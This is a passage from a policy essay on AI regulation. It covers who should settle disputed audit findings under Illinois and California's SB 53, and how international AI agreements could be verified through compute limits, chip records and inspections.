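If disputed test results are to bind developers, someone must be named to decide the disputes. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (WTOP News, 2026) reports that TechNet, an industry group, objected in the Illinois audit debate that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". The objection has merit, because an auditor who decides what "as appropriate" means is in effect writing the rule. One solution is to let auditors establish facts and leave contested interpretations to a public official, whose rulings could be appealed in court. The official would need to see unredacted evidence and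 rule by a deadline, since a ruling is no use once the next model has replaced the disputed one.

California has not built much of this yet. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. They consider this a good way to learn about risks that lawmakers do not yet understand well enough to regulate in detail, but say California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

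Seth and Sankarapu are harsher, arguing that SB 53 kept the concern with catastrophic risk from the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 but dropped its outside safety determinations and shutdown provisions. The two assessments are compatible because the Carnegie report mainly describes what the law could become. For now, the state has more ways to collect companies' claims than to check them. The report leaves California to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks should be. More detail would make all these rules easier to apply.

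### Agreements between countries

An international agreement on AI would face the same disputes without a court that both sides had to obey. Seth and Sankarapu discuss a 2025 proposal by Mauricio Baker and colleagues for verifying such agreements. It combines checks including secure hardware, site inspections, records of computing power, arrangements involving personnel, and information-sharing. These checks mainly concern the facilities and equipment that produce a model. They could help show whether a country had trained a model larger than an agreed limit, but would be less useful for determining what the model could do.

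An agreement that limited computing power would therefore be easier to enforce than one that limited abilities. Inspectors could check chips and records against a numerical limit, much as they checked the Al Samoud 2's range against the limit of 150 kilometres. A limit on the ability to carry out cyberattacks, for example, would raise all the disputes about proxies, test recognition and clean runs, this time between governments with more to hide than any company. But a computing limit is also a proxy. As developers learn to train models more efficiently, a model within the limit may become as dangerous as the ones the limit was meant to prevent, so the parties would have to agree on how to lower it.

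The countries in a treaty could also agree in advance on what happens when evidence is missing. For example, if a country could not account for a large number of its chips, the treaty could entitle the others to an inspection without first having to prove that the country had trained anything.
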